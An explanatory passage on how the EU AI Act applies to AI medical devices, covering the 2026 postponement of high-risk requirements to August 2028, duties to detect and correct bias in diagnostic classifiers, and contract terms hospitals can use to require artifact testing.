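The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers still have to follow the EU's medical device rules. Guides that give a date in 2026 or 2027 for the AI Act's requirements are out of date.

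A classifier already on the market by August 2028 will come under the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. Whether retraining counts as a significant change probably depends on how much it alters the product. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

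Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety. A shortcut that makes a classifier miss melanomas seems to be such a bias, although the duty is not specific to imaging marks. The 2026 regulation also provides a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Developers can rely on this legal basis to prepare before the high-risk requirements apply.

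The exact duties could still change. A new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on some of the Act's requirements where product laws already give equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed amending both the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

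A hospital that buys a classifier before August 2028 can't rely on the AI Act to secure artifact tests, but it can require them in the purchase contract. The contract can also give the hospital the right to see results for each combination of artifact and diagnosis and to receive notice before each retrained version is released.
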